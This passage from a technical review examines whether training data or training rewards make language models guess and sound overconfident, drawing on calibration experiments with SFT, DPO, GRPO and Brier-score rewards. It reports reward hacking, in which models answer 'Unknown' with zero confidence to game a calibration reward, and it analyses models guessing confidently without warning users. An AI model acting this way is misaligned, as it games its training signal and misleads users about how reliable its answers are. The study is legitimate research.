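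In the 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini declined just 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per 100 and got about 6 more right, so the additional answers were right less than 10% of the time. This is good evidence that its earlier refusals reflected gaps in its knowledge. The results also show that the two models knew about the same amount, and that most of the difference in their error rates came from how readily they guessed.

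Models don't follow the threshold rule precisely, even when the prompt states it. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same questions. Stating a penalty of 1 improved the scores of all four models. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by not answering at all.

### Why likelihood preserves doubt and reward removes it

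The threshold rule concerns abstention. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives a related argument for why RL might also raise token confidence. Pretraining and SFT use maximum likelihood, which rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs in the data, whereas RL rewards it for choosing whichever answer scores best.

An invented example shows how maximum likelihood differs from a correctness-only reward. Suppose that on a group of questions the model cannot tell apart, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Let q be the probability that the model gives to A. Under maximum likelihood, the average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. Moving to q = 0.99 raises the loss from 0.61 to 1.39, because the loss is large whenever B is right. Under a correctness-only reward, the average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which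 rises linearly to its maximum at q = 1.

RL therefore raises accuracy here from 58% to 70%, because the model stops sampling the less likely answer. But token confidence rises from 70% to 100%, so users and developers can no longer tell from it that A is wrong 30% of the time. Xie and colleagues extend the argument to DPO, which rewards widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, whatever their frequencies in the data.

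The argument gives the direction of the change but not its size. Developers stop training at some point, and many also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the example, with a penalty proportional to the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), the best value of q is about 0.78 with a penalty weight of 1 and about 0.99 with a weight of 0.1. Maximising reward can also favour declining to answer. If a wrong answer scored −3 points, answering A would have an expected score of 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, and training would push the model towards declining every time.

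Next-word prediction penalises wrong guesses, because any probability the model gives to a wrong word is unavailable for the right one. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a popular version of the guessing argument in which pretraining itself rewards correct guesses and leaves wrong ones unpunished. That describes a correctness-only reward better than it describes pretraining, which teaches the model to spread probability over many options, such as the possible surnames after "my friend Mr.". When the system has to write a single name, it picks one, and the sentence reads like a statement of fact even though the model may have given that name a probability of only 1%. The sentence contains no hedge, but the model's token confidence would still reveal the doubt.

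### How well the assumptions hold

Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text, which is unrealistic but does little to weaken their argument. They chose this assumption to show that errors would occur even in the best case, and the mistakes in real text should cause more. The assumption that facts are arbitrary matters more. The 2025 theorem assumes that every candidate answer is equally likely to be right and that nothing about other questions helps to find the right one. This is nearly true of birthdays but less true of a singer's birthplace, since the singer's language and nationality rule out most of the world's towns. A model could therefore do better on birthplaces than the theorem allows, though it might still be wrong most of the time.

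The original result depended on the assumption that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, shows that without this assumption the correction term grows with the number of training documents, and with enough documents the theorem no longer guarantees any errors. *Innovation* also separates two easily confused claims: that a calibrated model must make some errors, and that its error rate is roughly the share of facts missing from its training text. Simulations offer some support for the predicted link between rare facts and errors. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites experiments by Miao and Kearns, who found that errors varied with the novelty of the training set as expected.

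The theorem also assumes that test questions follow the same distribution as training questions. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say one may expect even more errors when it fails. That seems right for strange or misleading questions, but the mismatch could also reduce errors. If users ask mostly about famous people, the model will have seen most of the answers many times, even if many obscure people appear only once in its training text.

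The main limitation is that the once-seen result applies to models with a small δ, and developers don't release base models as search products. Vempala said in a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues that post-training could in principle reduce the error rate to zero. The 2025 paper gives the trivial example of a program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Other theorists have proved that models of broad classes of languages must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. Narrow coverage is acceptable in a search system, which needs to give only one right answer or an honest refusal.

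### What changes when the model can search

When a search gives the model a fact it lacks, the fact's rarity in the training text matters much less, because the model has to find and copy it instead of recalling it. Kalai and Vempala regard this as a good reason to look facts up, even in a database built only from the training text. They also see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, since a program could compare the model's claims with the document and filter out the mismatches. The theory therefore doesn't explain errors such as Google's wrong answer about Yo-Yo Ma, which came after its system had found the right website.

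The argument about guessing still applies when a model can search. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 20 of 100 questions and its search finds 15 of them. If the reward depends only on correctness, the best strategy for the remaining five is still to guess. The user would see far fewer wrong answers than without search, but would get no more warning about the ones that remained.

Retrieved text also brings back the problem of false sources. The threshold rule depends on p, the chance that the answer is right, and a confidently worded error on a retrieved page can make a wrong answer look very probable. Even a model that followed the rule perfectly, with a large penalty for mistakes, would repeat such an error.

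### Is the benchmark score the training reward?

The threshold rule describes real models only where developers train or select them on such a score. Search-R1, for example, is trained with an exact-match reward, which is the λ = 0 case, so the rule applies to it directly.

For commercial models, the link is less direct. In their announcement, Kalai and colleagues wrote that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage developers to build models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a ten-point scale on which a refusal might score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors might score 5 or 6.

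In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues test how selection by accuracy might work. They had each of the four large models answer every question twice, check whether its answers agreed, and decline to answer if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers for every model but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, all four models' scores improved, Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a useful fix, though the experiment doesn't show that any company has done so.

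Some evidence also counts against a strong version of the claim. OpenAI released a small GPT-5 model that declined half of the SimpleQA questions and had slightly lower accuracy than its predecessor, so benchmark pressure did not prevent the company from making a more cautious model. The reward explanation also fits poorly with OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which found that, without web browsing, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Reasoning models typically receive a lot of RL, so one might have expected them to decline fewer. OpenAI suggests that longer reasoning may help a model recognise what it doesn't know, and this could outweigh an incentive to guess.

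Even a reward that favours guessing may have little effect on guesses that are very unlikely to be right, because under GRPO the model learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails. With eight attempts that each have a 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds 57% of the time, and training then discourages any refusals in the group. If each attempt has a 1% chance, at least one succeeds only 8% of the time. The model could still pick up a habit of answering on easier questions and carry it over to harder ones, but we can't tell from the algebra whether it will.

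### How many errors arise, and how many reach the user

Taken together, the two halves give data and reward different jobs. The training data, along with whatever a search returns, largely determine how many questions the model cannot answer. The reward affects whether it answers them anyway. Suppose that a model faces 100 questions and has only a negligible chance of guessing the answers it lacks:

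| Scoring | 20 answers missing | 10 answers missing |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 20 wrong, 0 declined | 10 wrong, 0 declined |
| Penalty of 1 (λ = 1) | 0 wrong, 20 declined | 0 wrong, 10 declined |

Adding facts halves the number of wrong answers in the top row. Changing the reward eliminates wrong answers in both columns but adds no right answers.

This result depends on the model's ability to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. If it assigns a 90% probability to answers that are right only 40% of the time, it will keep answering despite a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, losing an average of 0.2 points per answer. Training with a penalty could correct this if something in the question or the model's own processing distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

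Training data can also produce part of the effect that the table attributes to the reward. If the SFT examples show refusals for exactly the questions the base model cannot answer, a model that imitates them well will also decline such questions, without any change to the reward. The theory separates what a model knows from its rule for when to answer, and developers can change that rule through either the examples or the reward.

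## Experiments that change the training objective

To find out whether rewards make a model overconfident, researchers need to compare models whose training differed only in how it scored their answers. The comparison that popularized the reward explanation didn't meet this standard. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plotted calibration for the base model and the finished model. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the finished model's did not. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites this report for the claim that instruction tuning and RL from human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

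The plots are weak evidence that RL rewards damaged calibration, because post-training also introduced example answers, human preference labels and a chat format, any of which could have caused the damage.

The chat format is the easiest of these to isolate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran six fine-tuned models with and without the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's. Fine-tuning alone raised the average ECE by 13 percentage points, and the template added fewer than 3. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, ran a similar test on 22,267 short factual questions. They counted the wrong answers to which a model gave a token confidence of at least 95%:

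| Model | Base model | Fine-tuned, plain prompt | Fine-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the model itself account for most of the increase, but their counts don't clearly support this. For Llama and Qwen, most of the additional errors appeared only with the chat format. Still, even on a plain prompt, all three fine-tuned models made at least four times as many of these errors as their base models, so the format doesn't explain the whole increase.

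### Calibration after each stage of training

Some developers of open models publish a copy of the model after each training stage, so researchers can compare the stages. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the successive versions of OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers. Huang and colleagues did the same for Tülu 3, an openly documented series built on the base model Llama 3.1 8B. Both models went through SFT, then DPO, then RL with an automatic check of correctness. The last column below shows what share of Tülu 3's answers with at least 95% confidence were wrong.

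| Stage | OLMo 2: ECE of token confidence | OLMo 2: ECE of stated confidence | Tülu 3: wrong answers at 95%+ | Tülu 3: share wrong at 95%+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | – | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 0.163 | 0.300 | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 | 621 | 12% |
| After RL | 0.212 | 0.205 | 852 | 13% |

The last column is more informative than the count of wrong answers, which can rise simply because a model reaches 95% confidence more often. The Llama base model's share was within the 5% that good calibration allows, but the SFT version's already exceeded it. The final RL stage raised the share by only about two points, less than either earlier stage did. Token confidence in OLMo 2 also deteriorated less during RL than during DPO.

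By contrast, the expected calibration error (ECE) of OLMo 2's stated confidence fell by almost a third between SFT and the end of RL. A researcher who looked only at stated confidence would conclude that DPO and RL had improved calibration.

The exact numbers for Tülu 3 are somewhat uncertain because Huang and colleagues' tables are inconsistent. One table lists 63 high-confidence errors for the Llama 3.1 base model and another lists 38. The tables also conflict on whether the standard fine-tuned version is more or less accurate than the base model. The upward trend is more credible than the individual counts because OLMo 2's token confidence shows it too.

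Results for Mistral 7B also suggest that DPO contributes to confident errors. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its exact wording. It found that a version trained by SFT and then DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT-only versions were better calibrated. Huang and colleagues tested a similar series of versions and, using a 95% confidence cut-off, counted 186 high-confidence errors for the base model, 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The fall to 13 is misleading because the SFT version's wrong answers were about four times as long as the base model's, and uncertainty over ordinary words such as "the" lowered their average token confidence. With an 80% cut-off, the SFT version made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

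Likelihood training should preserve calibration only with respect to its own examples, which could explain the deterioration during SFT in Tülu 3. If the example answers are always firm and correct, even on facts the model hasn't learned, a model that matches them will become confident on such questions whether or not it has learned the answer. The deterioration would then be an effect of the data.

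However, comparing stages can't establish this, because the stages differ in their questions and examples as well as their objectives. They also differ in length, so the small change during RL might only mean that the developers did little RL.

Tan, Yang and colleagues also found that, after post-training, OLMo 2 still contained most of the information needed for calibrated confidence, although its output probabilities no longer reflected it. When the base model assigned probabilities to the finished model's answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.027, compared with 0.212 for the finished model's own probabilities. They then trained a linear function to map the finished model's internal state to the base model's, without using an answer key, and this gave an ECE of 0.031.

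### The same examples under three objectives

Xie and colleagues came closer to changing only the objective. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one by SFT, one by GRPO with a correctness-only reward, and one by DPO. Each copy trained for 1,600 steps on the same collection of 35,000 examples. The seven test tasks included multiple-choice questions, school mathematics, and trivia with and without retrieved documents. For free-text answers, Xie and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as its confidence.

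| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT cut the ECE by almost four-fifths and made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Xie and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their averages support this only for DPO's AUROC, which fell. GRPO barely changed the AUROC, and both methods slightly lowered the ECE. Part of that drop in ECE probably comes from higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy even if the confidence stays the same.

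DPO's lower AUROC may come from how Xie and colleagues built its training pairs. They used a random wrong option as the rejected answer for multiple-choice questions and an empty string for mathematics and trivia. Real preference data contain plausible rival answers, which could have a different effect. DPO's AUROC fell furthest on mathematics, from 0.773 to 0.629. Its average over the other six tasks is 0.811, almost the same as the starting model's 0.812.

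Another problem is that Qwen's developers had already trained the starting model with GRPO. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can repair calibration after RL and that more GRPO does not, but not whether GRPO damages a well-calibrated model. SFT also had an advantage on the free-text tasks because the training data included the same "Is this answer correct?" questions that Xie and colleagues used to measure confidence. A model that learns the right frequencies of "Yes" and "No" on those questions is calibrated almost by definition.

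The trivia results without documents show most clearly how the objectives differ. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. After SFT, average confidence was 46% in a group with 44% right answers and 64% in the next group, which had 64% right. After GRPO, the corresponding groups were 44% and 67% right, but their average confidence was 1% and 96%. The theory predicts this jump when a model is rewarded only for correctness on a yes-or-no question, because the best strategy is then to say "Yes" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong.

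GRPO thus made the model too sure in both directions, but it reduced confident errors on this task. The starting model had already given 98% confidence to a group in which only 34% of the answers were right. Wrong answers in groups with average confidence above 95% fell from about 22% of all answers to 8%. A correctness-only reward can therefore reduce confident errors if the training questions ask the model to judge its own answers. Search agents such as Search-R1 don't have to do this in training.

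The difference in calibration matters for a system that searches only when it is unsure. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a cut-off. With the starting model, raising the cut-off from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a search from only 25% to 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence. With the SFT version, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. At a cut-off of 70%, the SFT version searched on 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from always searching.

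### When the model reasons before answering

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for three sizes of Qwen3, each trained on 500 multiple-choice questions that test common sense. For the 8-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced the ECE from 16.8% to 6.0%, while GRPO reduced it only to 14.8% but gave higher accuracy (84% against 81%). The smallest model's confidence was close to 100% on most questions both before and after GRPO.

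In this experiment, though, only the GRPO models reasoned before they answered. Once a model has written a paragraph concluding that the answer is B, the next token is almost certain to be "B", even if the reasoning was doubtful. Yaldiz and colleagues give a similar explanation. The final token only repeats a decision the model has already made, so its probability is weak evidence of whether the decision is right. GRPO can't correct this by favouring better-calibrated attempts, because the starting model hardly ever produces any. The near-certainty in their results may therefore come at least as much from reasoning first as from the reward.

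In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) avoided this difference by comparing only models that reason. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, one by SFT on correct solutions from a stronger model and another by GRPO with a correctness-only reward. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few tokens over the others.

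Before reasoning, the GRPO model tended to be more confident on problems it would get wrong than on those it would solve. Its average AUROC was 0.32, compared with 0.53 for SFT and 0.59 for the starting model, where 0.5 is no better than chance. After reasoning, however, the GRPO model's confidence was the most useful of the three. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote, either among all the solutions or among only the most confident tenth. Restricting the vote raised the GRPO model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4%.

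This result is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that RL destroys a model's knowledge of its own errors. It is less relevant to whether users get a warning, because the vote compares solutions to the same problem. A model could rank its attempts well and still be highly confident in the best of several wrong ones. The low score before reasoning may also mean little, because it depends only on how predictable the first token of the solution is.

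### Does confidence rise during RL itself?

The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning raises a model's confidence comes from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* by Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. Average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

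Higher accuracy can reduce the ECE without any change in confidence, so Ma and colleagues also used a version that counts only groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though the model was getting more problems right, because its confidence had risen more than its accuracy.

This is much better evidence than the GPT-4 plots because only one stage of training separates the two measurements. But Ma and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same problems with a likelihood objective, so practice at mathematics could itself have raised confidence. The starting model was also already badly overconfident, so RL made the problem somewhat worse but did not cause it.

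### Paying for accurate confidence

If a correctness-only reward is to blame, a reward that also depends on confidence should help, even with the same questions. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this by having a model state its confidence as a number q between 0 and 1 after each answer. They set the reward to

*reward = c − (q − c)²*

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a measure that forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. It is small when the stated confidence is close to what happened.

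Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 90% confidence, it earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 when the answer is right and −0.81 when it is wrong. The expected reward is 0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27. The same calculation for other levels of stated confidence gives:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward | Expected correctness-only reward |
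|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 | 0.3 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the reward favors honest confidence. The expected reward also increases with p, so training still favors the answers most likely to be right.

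However, this reward does not train the model to decline to answer. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, its reward is 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 10% gets an average reward of 0.01. A system trained this way would still answer every question, so its developer would have to add a rule to hide or flag answers with low stated confidence.

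Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had not been through post-training, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two passages. The model received eight passages with each question, but the researchers had removed one of the two relevant passages for a third of the questions and both for another third. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

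| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one point. It halved the error on the other question sets. Both RL versions used the same training questions and algorithm, so this is strong evidence that the choice of reward affects stated confidence.

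The evidence that a correctness-only reward creates overconfidence is weaker. After training with that reward, the model's ECE equalled its error rate on both kinds of test (0.37 and 0.46), as one would expect if it always stated 100% confidence. But the base model was already close to that, so the training had little room to raise stated confidence. If the base model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence on HotpotQA was about 93%, while its accuracy was 40%.

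The probabilities that the correctness-only model assigned to the words in its answers also helped to identify its weaker answers. On HotpotQA, these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for the confidence stated by the Brier-trained model. The correctness-only model's stated confidence scored 0.50, no better than chance. Its training had not rewarded it for indicating which answers were weaker.

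### Comparing reward functions

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained small Qwen and Gemma models with a range of rewards. Each reward gave one score for a right answer and another for a wrong one, and both scores could depend on the model's stated confidence. The correctness-only reward generally produced the most overconfident models, and models became less overconfident as the penalties for overconfidence grew. The exception was one combination of model and mathematics set, where many badly formatted answers distorted the results.

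A correctness-only reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, as the last column of the earlier worked example shows, so it gives the model no reason to state 100% instead of 30%. But it also doesn't correct overconfidence that the model already has or that develops as a side effect of training. The reward comparison is therefore stronger evidence that a better reward can remove stated overconfidence than that a correctness-only reward causes it. The causal claim is stronger for token confidence, because a correctness-only reward does favour concentrating probability on one answer.

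Tan, Lin and colleagues also found that accuracy fell to almost zero when they used only a calibration reward, the Brier score, with no reward for correctness. The model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. For this reason, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) kept a separate accuracy term in the reward they used in *CALIBER*.

The same problem can arise in a milder form when the reward includes a payment for correctness but the Brier penalty is too large. If the penalty is doubled, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. Giving up and stating 0% confidence earns zero, so it is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. On a HotpotQA set with some passages removed, this reward had its largest relative effect on the hardest questions:

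| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier, normal penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier, double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Tan, Lin and colleagues call this behaviour reward hacking and report that models under such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. That might be an improvement for a search system, and the reward explanation predicts this return of refusals after a change in scoring. But the method was hard to control. On one of the mathematics sets, the double penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level, while a model with the correctness-only reward got 53% of the easy questions right.

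Researchers disagree about how much a well-designed calibration reward reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss. Ma and colleagues tested the same reward on mathematics with Qwen3-8B and found a noticeable loss, which they attribute to a conflict between making the model more accurate and making it less confident. To avoid this conflict, they scored the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, so that each score affected only its own part of the text. Their version matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO, was 4.3 points more accurate than Damani and colleagues' method, and had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the starting model.

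Finlay and colleagues added a second confidence rating, which the model gives before reasoning. They scored it against the share of the model's attempts at the question that were correct. If three of eight attempts are right, the ideal rating before reasoning is 37.5% for all eight, while the ideal rating afterwards is 100% for the three right answers and 0% for the rest. On a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had less than half the ECE of the best method with only one rating. A search agent could in principle use the early rating to decide whether to search and the later one to decide whether to answer, but Finlay and colleagues tested neither use.

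### Human preferences as a reward

Commercial models also learn from human preferences, which can reward confidence directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) studies the reward models that stand in for human judges during RL. According to a summary by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, these reward models often favour highly confident responses whether or not they are correct, and so teach the language model to be overconfident. A reward based only on correctness, by contrast, ignores the tone of an answer. A biased reward model could explain why a system sounds sure of itself as well as why it guesses.

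Users of AI search systems may favour answers that look reliable. Search Arena, a 2025 study in which users voted between pairs of answers from these systems, found that users preferred answers with more citations, even when the citations were irrelevant. A company that trained a system on such votes would risk teaching it to add citations instead of checking claims. The study measured only users' preferences, so it doesn't show that any company's training had this effect.

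A biased preference label could belong to either the data explanation or the reward explanation, because it is part of the training data but affects the model through a reward. A practical test is what a developer would have to change to remove the overconfidence. If new labels on the same pairs of answers would be enough, with the algorithm unchanged, the cause is the data. If the overconfidence would persist even with fair labels, the cause is the objective. By this test, the excessive hedging in InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues partly blamed on their instructions to contractors, would count as a data problem.

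Preference training probably has faults in both its labels and its objective. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work that attributes miscalibration to "preference collapse", in which training for the preferred answer makes the model neglect other answers that might be correct. Better labels alone would not prevent this. Huang and colleagues found some evidence of a fault in the objective when they modified DPO, which normally sets no limit on how far training can widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers. They added a limit that becomes stricter when the model is uncertain. In long training runs with Mistral 7B, this reduced high-confidence errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO. The remaining errors could come from the labels, gaps in the model's knowledge or a limit that was too loose.

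### How far the results apply to search

Most of these experiments used mathematics or short factual questions, and the models had no search engine. The models were small, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many came from the Qwen family. In mathematics, a model can often check its work by reasoning for longer, but it cannot work out the birthplace of a singer it has never read about.

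The experiments closest to search supplied the models with documents. In the trivia task with up to five retrieved documents per question, Xie and colleagues found the same ordering as elsewhere. The ECE was 0.158 for the starting model, 0.150 after GRPO, 0.123 after DPO and 0.066 after SFT. Supplying documents therefore didn't remove the differences between objectives. But the models didn't choose queries or decide whether to search again, so we can infer little from these experiments about an agent that can respond to doubt by looking for more evidence.

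The HotpotQA experiments also don't settle what a model should do when the evidence is missing. In the version Tan, Lin and colleagues used, a model without the relevant passages had to rely on what it had learned in training, and its response was still graded against the original answer. They note that a developer could instead want the model to say, with full confidence, that it doesn't have enough information. Their scoring would have counted that response as wrong.

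## Experiments that change the training data

The reverse experiment keeps the objective fixed and changes the training data. Researchers have varied the facts in the training text and the questions a model practises on in RL, and have trained models on example answers that decline or state a level of confidence.

### Facts that appear only once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link that Kalai and Vempala predicted between false statements and facts that appear only once in the training data. They did this by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. These are much simpler than modern language models, but researchers can train thousands of them and control every property of the data. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor,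 a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They drew 10,000 lists for each training set. In some sets almost every list appeared several times, and in others almost every list appeared once.

As the once-seen share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false lists in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The theory predicts an increase, but this slope is half what its simple version ("20% once-seen facts, 20% errors") suggests. However, the full theorem subtracts a term for miscalibration, and the models' miscalibration also rose with the once-seen share. Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varied a lot between kinds of model, so their 50% is a poor guide to any particular search system.

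They then fine-tuned two families of older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 synthetic biographies, varying the share of facts that appeared only once from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models made fewer false statements when that share was lower.

Miao and Kearns also reduced false statements without adding any facts. In a training set with a once-seen share of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. The smallest model's rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%, but its calibration got worse. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees errors only in models that are close to calibrated.

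The benefit for a search system is doubtful, though. The 40% comes from free generation, where the prompt doesn't specify a subject. A model trained on some biographies ten times as often may write about those people more, which would lower its error rate without making it more reliable on anyone else. In a search system, the user picks the subject. When Miao and Kearns prompted the model for specific facts, such as a person's birthday, its error rate ended about where it was before the repetition, whereas ordinary training continued to reduce it slowly. In GPT-2, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10%.

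*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* describes a similar experiment with newer models and facts that partly follow rules. The researchers trained the open models gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b to name a material's chemical formula from its elements and properties. Here, a once-seen fact was a combination of elements that appeared in only one training example. For gpt-oss-20b, tested on unseen materials from the same database, a higher once-seen share led to more false formulas but also more correct ones. Correct formulas became more common even when every training set contained the same 5,000 combinations, so the variety of the data does not explain the gain.

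A model can sometimes infer a compound's formula from similar compounds, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday. For facts that can be inferred this way, rare examples in the training data lead to some right answers as well as wrong ones, and a developer who removed those examples to reduce errors would probably lose the right answers too.

These experiments are good evidence that how often a fact appears in the training data affects how often models are wrong. They did not measure refusals, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would warn the user.

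### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

New facts in SFT data can also do harm. The people or stronger models that write SFT examples often include facts that the model being trained didn't learn in pretraining, and several researchers have suggested that imitating such examples teaches it to make things up.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S. They used ten different prompts to collect 170 answers to each question from the base model, and classed a fact as unknown if all 170 were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets containing different kinds of fact. Two of these sets show the main result. The percentages are accuracy on questions not in the fine-tuning set.

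| Fine-tuning examples | All questions: early stop | All questions: 50 passes | Well-known facts: early stop | Well-known facts: 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the model recalled inconsistently | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown facts | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes through the unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers on 44% of the facts it had previously got right under every prompt. The damage was much smaller when Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, usually after five to ten passes. By then the model had learned most of the known examples in a mixed set but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones before training made almost no difference. The harm therefore came from learning the new facts rather than merely seeing them. The model also got worse at answering questions about kinds of fact absent from the fine-tuning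 set, though less so.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open Qwen and Llama models. In their main example, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, its accuracy ended at 96%.

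Kaplan and colleagues then compared three explanations of the loss. The model might be learning to answer whether or not it knows, it might be running out of room to store facts, or the new facts might interfere with similar old ones. They invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some places had names that resembled real cities, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Training on a million city-like names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while training on a million codes reduced it by no more than 4. With 10,000 places and four kinds of name, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for the most city-like names.

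If the model had only been learning to answer without knowing, the codes should have done as much harm as the names, since it knew nothing about either. Running out of room would also have affected both. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that interference caused the forgetting, but weaker evidence against the idea that such training encourages guessing. Kaplan and colleagues measured how many known facts the model got wrong, whereas a habit of guessing would show up on questions the model had never been able to answer and could have declined.

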